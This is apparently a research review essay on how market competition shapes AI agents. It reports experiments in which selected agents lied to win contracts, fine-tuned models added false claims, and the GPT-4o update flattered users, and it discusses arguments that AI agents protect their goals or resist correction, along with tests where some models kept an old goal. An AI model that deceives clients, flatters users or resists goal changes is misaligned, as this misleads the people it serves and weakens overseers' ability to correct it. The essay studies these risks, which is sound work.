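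The case for general models is that they keep improving while a tuned model stays the same. Suppose tuning puts a model 0.3 standard deviations ahead of general models on a company's task. In Zhang and colleagues' data, general models in use for programming improved by about one standard deviation a year. At that rate, the tuned model would lose its lead in less than four months. The company could tune a newer model, but would have to pay for tuning and testing again. A tuned model stays worth using for longer if the task needs information that general models cannot get, such as a company's private records, or if a general model is already good enough and only price matters.

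Specialised models have a small share of the open market. From mid-2024, 81–97% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models that Zhang and colleagues could match to test scores. The rest went mostly to small untested models and versions fine-tuned by the public, which together had at most about a fifth of the total. However, the data don't include tuned models that companies run on their own computers, and private specialised models are most likely to be found there.

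Borthwick's results suggest that developers can also specialise by building an agent from general models. The evolved paper-finding agent scored higher than the best general-purpose agent and cost $3.15 less per query. Evolving an agent cost between $34 and $368, so the saving would cover even the highest cost after about 117 queries. Developers can also replace a model inside such an agent when a better one appears, although the agent may then need further changes. This is good evidence for specialised agents on two tasks, but not for small specialised models, since the agents relied on some of the most capable general models.

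### Is a cheap model just last year's capability?

Many cheap models build on more capable ones that came before. Some developers distil them from stronger models, while others use published methods or release smaller versions of their own flagships. DeepSeek said in September that its cheap V4.1 Flash beat its previous flagship on several tests. A buyer who chooses a cheap model may therefore be getting capability that was expensive until recently.

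Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability fell by about 71% a year. It fell because new models offered more for the money, and sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model. So buyers abandon last year's flagship but can buy similar capability in a newer, cheaper model.

They also used the savings to buy better models. The average price paid per token fell by only about 17% a year, far less than the price of a given level of capability did. GPT-4, the best model available in 2023, scored 0.24 on the test index that Demirer and colleagues used. By the end of 2025, half of all OpenRouter tokens came from models that scored at least 0.44, although the best model scored over 0.7.

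Some cheap models are close to the frontier, and others are better at one task than another, so "last year's capability" does not describe them all. The data also cannot show how much cheap models depend on copying, because prices would follow the same pattern if a developer had discovered the same methods independently. Cheaper models have not made the newest capability cheap either. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, but did not clearly fall for flagships.

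If cheap models do depend on expensive ones, enough buyers must pay for the newest models soon after launch to fund the next ones. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a frontier model earning at a rate of $1 billion a year four weeks after launch would bring in only about $400 million over its life if the market stopped growing.

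## Can competition make AI agents less accurate or less honest?

A buyer who pays by the token saves money when an agent writes less. If the buyer notices wrong answers, an agent that saves tokens by making mistakes will lose the work. If the buyer doesn't notice, the agent may keep the work and its owner may run more copies of it. Pilgrim and colleagues compared the two cases by setting up small markets where agents could go bankrupt.

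### A market for arithmetic

Each market had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents had no calculator and extended thinking was off, so they could work through the steps only by writing them out in their responses.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer but did not charge for tokens. The other charged one unit for every token an agent wrote and had no fine for wrong answers. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Sonnet 4.6 write a variation of that survivor's prompt.

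Nobody told the agents how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt. The model that rewrote the prompts wasn't given the rules either. The agents received no feedback and kept no memories, so an agent couldn't decide to do less careful work to save money. Behaviour could change only because some prompts survived and others did not.

At the start, the average agent lost slightly over 200 units a round in either market, enough to bankrupt it in the fifth round. To break even, it had to be right 80% of the time in one market or use no more than 100 tokens in the other. These are the averages over ten runs of each market, together with a control that had no payments or bankruptcies:

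| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 843 → 471 |
| Tokens charged | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 835 → 1,600 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 816 → 572 |

Charging for tokens halved the length of answers but nearly doubled the number of tokens needed to get a correct one. A customer who needed correct answers would therefore have got better value from the market where agents could write as much as they liked. The average agent in the token market was still losing 60 units in the last round, so answers would probably have become even shorter in a longer experiment.

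Where agents were fined for errors, the surviving prompts contained phrases such as "You are a rigorous mathematics assistant" and "Double-check your calculations". Where agents paid for tokens, the prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs of the token market, every agent left at the end descended from the same one of the original 20, which never happened in the control.

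In the control, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. Prompts could still vary and pass on their traits, but profitable ones had no advantage. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. This could be chance, since there were only ten runs, or Sonnet may tend to make prompts more thorough when it rewrites them. If so, rewriting produced about half of the improvement in the market that fined errors, and selection produced the rest. The fall in accuracy in the token market is the clearer result, because selection there had to overcome any such tendency.

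The experiment used one model and one kind of problem, and the agents never traded or communicated. It also had no market with both a charge for tokens and a fine for errors, which a sensible buyer would use together. By the last round, agents in the market with fines wrote 283 more tokens per answer than those in the token market, and their accuracy was 84 percentage points higher. As a rough estimate from these averages, if both rules applied and each token cost one unit, the accurate agents would do better whenever the fine was above about 337 units. The 500-unit fine would have been enough, although the payment per answer would have had to rise for agents to stay in business. An agent between the two extremes might do better than both.

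### How selection on one trait moves another

The token market put no price on accuracy, yet accuracy collapsed. The biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold (1983) gave the standard account of such side effects in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*. Their formula for the change in a population's average traits after one generation is

Δz = **G**β.

Here Δz lists the change in each trait. The selection gradient, β, lists how strongly each trait affects fitness when the other traits stay the same. The covariance matrix, **G**, shows how much inherited variation each trait has and how far the traits vary together.

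Across the 1,751 agents in the arithmetic experiment, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. If both traits are measured in standard deviations, the formula becomes

change in token use = β(tokens) + 0.82 × β(accuracy)

change in accuracy = 0.82 × β(tokens) + β(accuracy).

Suppose a market charges for tokens, which puts a gradient of −0.5 on token use. Accuracy doesn't affect payment, so its gradient is zero. Token use then falls by 0.5 standard deviations and accuracy by 0.41, almost as much as if the market had penalised correct answers directly.

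If the market also penalizes errors, adding a gradient of +0.5 on accuracy, token use falls by only 0.09 standard deviations and accuracy rises by the same amount. Both traits improve, but less than a fifth as fast as either would if it were the only one under selection. If either gradient is more than about 1.22 times as strong as the other, one trait improves and the other gets worse. A buyer who wants agents that are both brief and accurate therefore has to set the two penalties fairly carefully, or wait a long time for both traits to improve.

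This example is only an illustration, because **G** should contain inherited variation, but the 0.82 comes from the agents' behavior, which was partly luck. The formula also leaves out any tendency of the rewriting to push prompts in one direction.

The correlation was about as strong in the control as in the two markets, so selection did not create it. It came from the model and the task, since Sonnet needs written steps to multiply five-digit numbers. With a calculator, an agent could answer briefly and correctly, and charging for tokens might do no harm. Pilgrim and colleagues chose a link already known to researchers, but others are harder to foresee. They cite an experiment in which fine-tuning models to write insecure code also made them behave badly in ways unrelated to code.

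### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

The silent calculators gave wrong answers without trying to mislead anyone. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which agents had a reason to lie. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents compete for a contract, and neither can do everything the client wants. In one scenario, a client needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, while a senior one could finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500.

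GPT-4o plays the client and has only the information the bidders give it. A second copy acts as auditor, comparing each statement with the bidder's true costs and abilities. Because a model does both jobs, the researchers had two people judge 50 of the sessions. These judges agreed with the client's choice 96% of the time and mostly agreed with the auditor about which statements were deceptive.

After a session, one of the two bidders learned whether it had won, reflected on why, and rewrote its own instructions. Ying and colleagues call this evolution, but each agent revised its instructions only once, and no agents died out or multiplied. These results are for instructions that neither allowed nor forbade deception. Reasoning models generate intermediate steps before they answer.

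| | Reasoning model? | Contracts won | Turns containing a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | 6% → 48% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 10% → 40% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 4% → 36% | 54% → 70% |
| Qwen3-Max | No | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% |
| Kimi K2 | No | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% |

All six models won more contracts and lied more after the revision. But they had already been lying in 84–94% of sessions, so competition only made them somewhat more deceptive. The average number of false claims per session rose from 3.3 to 3.7, which can hardly explain why the agents won six times as many contracts. They may also have learned to respond better to what the client wanted.

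The earlier win rates come from a test in which each bidder made one proposal and the client had to name a winner, yet the two sides' rates add up to far less than 100%. Ying and colleagues do not explain the gap. If the client often failed to choose anyone, part of the later improvement may be unrelated to the bidders' strategies.

Ying and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models put more effort into lying without winning more. In their results, reasoning did not clearly hurt, but the differences are too small and inconsistent to show that it helped. They note that when the instructions allowed deception, GPT-5 won 46% of contracts after its revision and Qwen won 56%. But the three reasoning models together won 41% of contracts in the table, compared with 32% for the others, and they were also ahead when the instructions allowed deception. The low win rates that Ying and colleagues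 cite from longer debates come from matches between two reasoning models, one of which had to lose. In the only pairing of a reasoning model with another kind, the reasoning model, Gemini, won 78% of contracts against Qwen.

In a smaller test with ten scenarios and three models, some agents were advised to win by being the best option and not to lie, while others were encouraged to deceive. Gemini won every contract when advised to be honest. But agents given this advice still said something false in about 40% of turns, and Gemini and Kimi made more false claims in total than agents given no advice. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a truthful bidder would have done.

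Deceptive strategies carried over to new clients better than honest ones. When agents took a strategy from one scenario to nine others, Gemini and Qwen won every contract if they had been advised to deceive, but Qwen won only 67% if it had been advised to be honest. A deceptive bidder can promise whatever a new client wants, even if it lacks the strengths an honest pitch would need.

### Models trained to win over an audience

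Ying's agents changed their instructions, but developers can also change a model's weights. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to produce the winning versions. The results below come from a second method, in which they also trained the model to predict what the simulated people thought of each version.

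A tie between the trained and the original model would be a 50% win rate. GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims:

| | Win rate against the original model | Messages with false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
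| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description gave no material. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where the rate of false posts rose 189%, from about 17 in a thousand to about 48. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more truthful as they became more popular.

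The false claims were too rare to account for most of the models' success. Llama's sales pitches gained 5.9 percentage points, while the share containing a false claim rose by only 0.3 points. Even if each additional false claim had turned a certain loss into a certain win, the other 5.6 points would need a different explanation. Dishonesty seems to have accompanied the gains more than it caused them, so a company that filtered out the false pitches might keep nearly all of its additional sales.

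Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the simulated result. The findings about honesty are less robust. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories, misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric still increased on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

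### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

A similar process affected ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company made the update. During training, the model writes responses, other systems score them, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind that scores well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

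The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI thinks that several changes, which had each looked useful separately, together weakened the main score that had limited flattery. The thumbs-up data probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users in an A/B test before releasing it, and they liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

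*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), traces the problem to March, when OpenAI's leaders began receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them unusually well. The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, adds that the flattering version won its A/B test because people came back to it more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected, but managers approved the release. The investigation also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases don't establish how often ChatGPT caused the crisis.

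An A/B test is a small case of breeder selection in which a company compares two variants and releases the winner to everyone. OpenAI's test measured whether people returned, and flattery raised the return rate. The Decoder reported that the version OpenAI restored was also prone to flattery. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem was industry-wide and that solving it would require substantial changes to training.

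### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made the newer GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described depending on it for work.

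Some people who relied on GPT-4o for creative work thought GPT-5 was worse at it, so not everyone who preferred GPT-4o was choosing a pleasant model over a capable one. Others objected mainly to losing the choice of model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of what most users wanted.

The campaign continued long after OpenAI restored the model. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts up to March 2026. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day, a share Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people.

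GPT-4o lost almost all its users, but some of its traits carried over to later models. OpenAI says that feedback from people who preferred its warmth directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier tone. Competition added to the pressure. The Decoder reports that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" because GPT-5 was not connecting with users emotionally, and cited the greatest competitive pressure the company had seen.

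OpenAI selected for the warmth people liked, but also against some of its effects. From September 2025, it could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, regardless of which one the user had picked. It also counted a reduction in emotional dependence on the chatbot as an improvement in GPT-5. Many of the campaigners wanted the opposite.

### When checking makes accuracy pay

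In the arithmetic market, fines reversed the effect of competition, but the researchers checked every answer, and real customers may check only some. Using the earlier estimate for a market that also charges for tokens, a fine of 500 units would favour the accurate agents only if customers checked at least 67% of answers. With a fine of 5,000, checking 7% would be enough. If customers checked 7%, an agent that is right 94% of the time would pay a fine about once in 240 answers, and one that is right 10% of the time about once in 16.

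The same reasoning applies to lies. Suppose an honest bidder wins 30% of contracts, a dishonest one wins 40%, and each contract brings a profit of $1,000. If the client discovers the lie with probability *d* and the bidder then loses *L*, honesty earns more when

0.3 × $1,000 > 0.4 × ($1,000 − *dL*),

or whenever *dL* is more than $250. A client always finds out when a developer misses a 14-day deadline, so a penalty of just over $250 is enough to make that lie unprofitable. If the client discovers only one false claim in ten, the penalty has to exceed $2,500. Selection could therefore push agents towards claims that are hard to check, such as how carefully they test their software.

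In Ying's experiment, *d* was zero because the session ended when the client chose a bidder, so nobody had to deliver the online shop. The simulated shoppers in El and Zou's experiment never received the watch case either. El and Zou note that real customers can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented details, which might reduce the dishonesty they found.

### Reputation and liability

A damaged reputation can deter lying as a fine would. If satisfied clients typically give a bidder three more contracts, losing them costs the bidder $3,000, which is enough to deter a lie that clients discover one time in ten. The deterrent works only if the bad reputation stays with whoever profits from the lie. An owner can retire a distrusted agent and launch a copy under another name within minutes, so clients need to know who owns an agent and what that owner's other agents have done.

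Reputation also depends on customers recognising bad work, and Project Deal's participants did not notice when a weaker agent got them worse prices. Flattery is even harder to punish through reputation, because the people it misleads may give the flattering agent the best reviews. After the April update, OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. Its staff could then block a model that users appear to prefer, but only if managers accept slower growth.

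Liability matters most when someone other than the customer bears the harm. A false post about a bombing may please its readers and bring its author more attention, but it misinforms the public. As El and Zou note, companies usually pay for such harm only if a court finds them liable. American consumer law already prohibits deceptive sales claims, so making up the claim that a watch case is silicone could be illegal. Developers can also refuse to train models for some uses. OpenAI's training service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o mini on election material, but it had no comparable block on training for sales or social media.

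All three remedies depend on finding the problem, and automated checks miss some of it. In a small test of El and Zou's checks, GPT-4o missed four of the ten messages that human reviewers judged to encourage harmful behaviour. Asking the agents is also unreliable. In Ying's experiment, Gemini failed to acknowledge about a third of its own deception after it had been advised to deceive, sometimes because it had reclassified a lie as a legitimate tactic. If a company keeps copying the agents that pass its checks, the kinds of dishonesty they miss can become more common while the measured rate of dishonesty falls.

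## Do agents with stable goals outcompete agents whose goals drift?

El and Zou told their models to stay truthful, but training them to be popular made most of them less truthful, even though the instructions stayed the same. Whether an agent that keeps to its goal does better in the long run depends on what "goal stability" means.

An agent stays on task if it keeps doing the job its owner gave it, such as processing claims all week without starting to redesign the claims form. A line of agents preserves its values if later versions and copies have the same priorities as the original. An agent resists change if it keeps its goal even when its owner tries to replace it.

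Buyers want agents that stay on task, but an agent that resists changes to its goals could be a hazard to them. An insurer that decides to put accuracy ahead of speed needs its agents to accept the new goal. AI safety researchers call a system's willingness to accept such corrections corrigibility. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Inherited Goal Drift* that agents robust to drift may not be corrigible.

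### Why an agent might protect its goals

In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that a system able to rewrite itself will be especially careful not to change its goals. It would benefit from a faster algorithm for the rest of its existence, but if it changed its goals, all its later work would serve a different purpose. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a post on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a robot that values only chess. The robot would resist an update that made it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

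*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls this tendency goal-content integrity and limits it to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. An intelligent agent will often change its subgoals as it learns. For example, the chess robot might give up a favourite opening but would keep playing chess.

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow for exceptions, and competition could cause some of them. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that partners will trust it. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to change its goals and promote a marketer's products.

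These are reasons for an agent with foresight to protect its goals, but not reasons to think that doing so would help it beat its rivals. Omohundro connects the two by arguing that rivals can exploit inconsistent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers supplier A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 each time to switch to a supplier it prefers. After three switches it is back with its first supplier and has lost $3. Drift can have a similar effect over time. If moving a portfolio between clean and polluting companies costs 2% in fees, an agent whose priorities reverse five times loses almost 10%.

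However, Omohundro notes that economic competition and evolution act only on the weaknesses that rivals currently exploit. An agent that drifts once and then keeps its new goal doesn't cycle between goals, so nobody can exploit it this way.

### Copies that share a goal

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) gives a more direct reason why agents with stable goals might win. The paper is about software that closely imitates individual human brains, but Shulman applies the argument to intelligent programs in general in the talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010).

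Suppose an owner saves a program at its most productive, starts a fresh copy for each short job and deletes the copy when the job is done. All the copies start with the same motives, so the owner can learn those motives by thoroughly testing the saved version. Deleting the copies so soon leaves little time for their experiences to change their values. Such copies could cooperate without contracts or courts. For example, a group that had paid to develop a better training method could limit how many copies it made, to keep the price of its work high, without worrying that some members would break the agreement. Shulman expects even a modest advantage of this kind to drive out rivals in a market where wages barely cover the cost of computing.

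Language-model agents already have part of this advantage, since their owners can start any number of copies from the same weights. But agents with the same weights can have different goals. In Anthropic's experiment with three agents rewriting one program, copies of the same model shut down each other's work because they had conflicting instructions. Copies can conflict even when they have the same instruction, for example if each is told to get the best price for its owner and one owner is buying from the other.

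The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that contracts, property rights and trade could provide most of the same benefits more efficiently. Copies that work on different tasks also learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learned into one mind. If every copy has to come from a single template, the copies may be mediocre at each task. Hanson accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would cooperate somewhat more easily, but sees no reason for this to extend to much larger groups.

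### How accurate does copying have to be?

The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that selection can preserve a genetic message only if copying is accurate enough. Suppose the best sequence has *L* letters, the chance of copying each letter correctly is *q*, and the sequence leaves σ times as many copies as its mutants do. The chance of a perfect copy is *q*^*L*. If mutants practically never change back, the sequence survives only when

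σ × *q*^*L* > 1.

Below this limit, the error threshold, mistakes accumulate faster than selection can remove them, so even the fittest sequence disappears.

The same calculation applies to a system prompt with ten rules. Suppose owners copy an agent 1.2 times as often if it follows all ten rules, and a model rewrites the prompt for each copy. If each rule has a 1% chance of being lost, all ten survive a rewrite about 90.4% of the time. Since 1.2 × 0.904 is about 1.085, which is more than one, the full set persists, but only about 43% of agents have it in the long run. If each rule has a 3% chance of being lost, all ten survive only 73.7% of the time. Since 1.2 × 0.737 is less than one, the full set eventually disappears.

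Computers can copy weights and prompts almost perfectly, so the threshold matters mainly when copying involves rewriting, such as when a model edits prompts, as in Pilgrim's arithmetic market, or an agent summarises its notes for a successor. But prompts also improve through rewriting, so an owner may want to keep the rules about goals fixed and let the rest vary.

Owners can also limit drift by restarting agents from a saved version. If each copy of an agent has a 1% chance of drifting on each task and never recovers, about 37% of copies will still have their original goal after 100 tasks. If the owner restarts every copy every ten tasks, the share stays at about 90% or higher. Restarting also erases what the agent has learned unless the owner keeps its notes, which may reintroduce the drift.

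### When a fixed goal becomes a burden

Keeping the same goal helps an agent compete only while pursuing that goal is profitable. Suppose a company's agents have the goal of selling printed road maps. Once drivers start navigating by phone, the agents that stick most closely to this goal lose the most money, while an agent that has drifted into selling phone holders may survive.

This is mainly an argument against narrow final goals. If the agents' final goal were to make money for the company, selling maps would be a subgoal that they could drop without their final goal drifting. A company can also give its agents a new goal when the market changes, as long as they accept it. An agent that stays on task but accepts corrections therefore has most of the benefits of stability and can still adapt.

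Over very long periods, competition may favour some final goals over others. Suppose two groups of agents start with equal wealth and earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a tenth of its earnings on art and so grows by 9%. Although the second group's goal never changes, its share of the total wealth falls to about 29% after 100 years and about 1% after 500.

In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson predicted that enough selection would produce descendants, biological or artificial, that knowingly value having more descendants. Governments could change what reproduction requires, but selection would then reward skill at winning the government's favour. Hanson thinks that only stopping evolution, or nearly stopping it, would prevent this outcome, and that a civilisation that did so might decay.

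Hanson later partly reversed this prediction in *More On Evolved Values*. Agents need allies, and they can attract them by publicly committing to particular values. Groups might therefore keep professing different values, even if their members privately cared most about long-term influence. If so, an agent's stated goals would be weak evidence of what selection had favoured.

Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* considered the possibility that competition among digital minds would remove humour, happiness and even conscious experience. Shulman shares part of this worry. Competition could force owners to adopt alterations that make programs more productive, even if those alterations might change the programs' values. Competition that favours trustworthy copies could therefore also destroy the values that made them trustworthy.

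In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may be a historical example. Early farmers were less well fed and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

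Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation among many powers, or defences so good that communities could ignore their rivals. Suppose the chance of a world government is 40%, the chance of strong cooperation if there is no world government is 30%, and the chance of strong defences if there is neither is also 30%. The chance that none of them occurs is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 29%. If preventing an evolutionary future requires at least one of them, the chance of such a future is at least 29%. These percentages are invented, but to dismiss the possibility, someone would have to be much more confident than this that at least one condition will be met.

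Advanced AI could also make values easier to preserve. It would not have to age or die, it could store complex goals without loss, and its owners might be able to reset it if it drifted. Assadi also points out that many practices, such as strict limits on nuclear power, survive today even though they seem to put countries at a disadvantage. Technology may be changing too fast for selection to remove these practices, but selection could remove them if progress slowed.

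### Can every agent copy the winning strategy?

The art lovers' share of the wealth in the earlier example shrank because they spent money every year. They could instead have reinvested everything for 500 years and bought art afterwards. Growth would then have been a subgoal, and they would have kept both their final goal and their half of the wealth.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano generalised this idea in the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that whatever strategy an AI with harmful goals could use to gain lasting influence, people with similar resources and AI that works for them could use just as well. If people start with 99% of the world's resources and an AI with harmful goals starts with 1%, both can invest in the same way and keep their shares. The name comes from game theory, where some proofs work by letting one player borrow the other's strategy. Christiano meant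 it as a premise to assume for the sake of argument, for example when arguing for a particular way of making AI safe.

If the assumption holds, competition does not favour any particular final goal, but stability still matters. An agent whose goal drifts during those 500 years of saving will spend its wealth on something other than its original goal.

The assumption can fail in several ways. Some goals require spending during the competition, since people need food and medical care to survive it. It is also easier to train AI to pursue a goal that people can measure, such as profit, than one that is hard to check, such as a fair society. And an agent's goals may rule out the winning strategy. For example, an honest bidder cannot copy the false promises that won contracts in Ying's experiment.

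Threats are another problem. Suppose agents A and B both want to run a business. A values running it at 10, letting B run it at 7, and its collapse at 0. B values running it at 10 and anything else at 0. Either can start a fight, which it wins 60% of the time and which otherwise destroys the business, so starting a fight is worth 6 to either agent. B is willing to fight because it gains nothing by giving way. A could also fight, but it does better by giving way, which is worth 7, because it cares whether the business survives.

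### Measuring drift in a simulated fund

Experiments on language models have mostly tested whether agents stay on task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (*Technical Report*, 2025) had four models manage a simulated investment fund, with each step representing a quarter of a year. The system prompt gave the agent one goal, such as reducing the emissions of the companies in the fund. Emails and news articles then pushed it towards a conflicting goal, such as profit, without directly telling it to change its goal. The researchers ran each test 20 times.

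The drift score is the share of its budget an agent invested in line with its goal without pressure, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. In 30-step runs with a prompt that told agents only to maximise profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. All four drifted much less when the prompt also told them to ignore emissions completely.

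In a harder test, agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. Even after 64 steps of seeking profit, which took over 90,000 tokens, it invested new money correctly and drifted only slightly, by failing to sell old holdings. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length, which caused little drift. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased as these examples accumulated. This suggests that agents drift partly because they imitate their own past behaviour, and that a long history alone is not enough to cause it. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

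Menon and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, usually running each version ten times. Only the old GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably over 30 steps under pressure. But when newer models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had managed for 30 steps, several continued its drift. In a separate test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to reducing emissions after 15 steps.

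| | After taking over from a drifting agent | After the goal changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the assigned goal | Switched |
| GPT-5-mini | Returned to the assigned goal | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but pursued it imperfectly | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but pursued it imperfectly | Switched |
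| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | Drifted further | Switched |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifted further | Kept the old goal |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning also kept the old goal. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether such models had missed the change or ignored it, so this may not be the deliberate self-protection Omohundro described. GPT-5.1 stayed on task and also accepted a new goal, which suggests a steady agent can still be corrigible, at least in a simple test.

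Inherited drift could be a problem for companies that route work between models. If a cheap model starts a job and a stronger one takes over, the stronger model may continue the cheap one's mistakes. Giving the stronger model only the original instructions and the current state of the work might prevent this, but the model would lose any useful information in the history.

The results also depend on the task. Menon and colleagues told agents sorting patients in a simulated emergency room to put the insured first, while deaths and messages from administrators pushed them to treat the sickest first. Most newer models followed their orders for 45 steps, and most returned to those orders when they took over from GPT-4o mini. In this test, drifting meant moving towards what many people would consider the better policy. A hospital might pay for an agent that never drifted, but its uninsured patients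 would be worse off.

### Do stronger models drift less?

If more capable models also hold their goals more steadily, buyers who choose models for capability would make stable goals more common too. The comparison between generations suggests this link, since GPT-4o mini drifted in conditions where every newer model in Menon's main test held steady. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also better than the weaker Haiku at returning to an earlier goal.

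Other results do not fit the pattern of more capable models drifting less. With the simple profit prompt, Arike's two stronger models drifted more than the two weaker ones. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5, recovered from inherited drift more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reasoning helped Sonnet accept a new goal, but in the emergency room setting, Sonnet drifted under pressure only when it reasoned. Developers have also changed how they train models to follow instructions, so the improvement between generations may not come from greater capability. These tests included only about a dozen models and settings, none newer than 2025, and most of the newer models scored too close to zero in the basic test to be ranked.

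A buyer also couldn't reliably tell from a quick test of obedience whether an agent's goals will drift. When a user's message contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model outside the GPT-5 family, but it was among the models most prone to drift in other tests. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user in this test, but they reliably switched goals when the system prompt changed.

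### What is stability worth?

Neither Arike's team nor Menon's had agents compete for customers or copied the most successful agents. Apparently no one has measured how much the market rewards stable goals. The reward would depend on how much damage a drifting agent does before someone notices.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each has a 0.1% chance of drifting on any day. On average, one copy a day starts to drift, and each drifting copy costs the company $200 a day until staff catch it. If staff check every copy once a week, a drifting copy goes unnoticed for three and a half days on average. Drift then costs the company about $700 a day, so it should pay up to 70 cents extra per copy per day for an agent that never drifts. If staff check only every 30 days, it should pay up to $3 extra.

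If the company instead restarts every copy each night from a saved version, drift lasts half a day on average and costs only ten cents a day per copy. A cheap agent that drifts could then compete with a steadier one. Stability would be worth more in an agent that manages a long project or a customer relationship, because restarting it every night would erase what it had learned.

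## Does the race among AI developers reward the most capable system?

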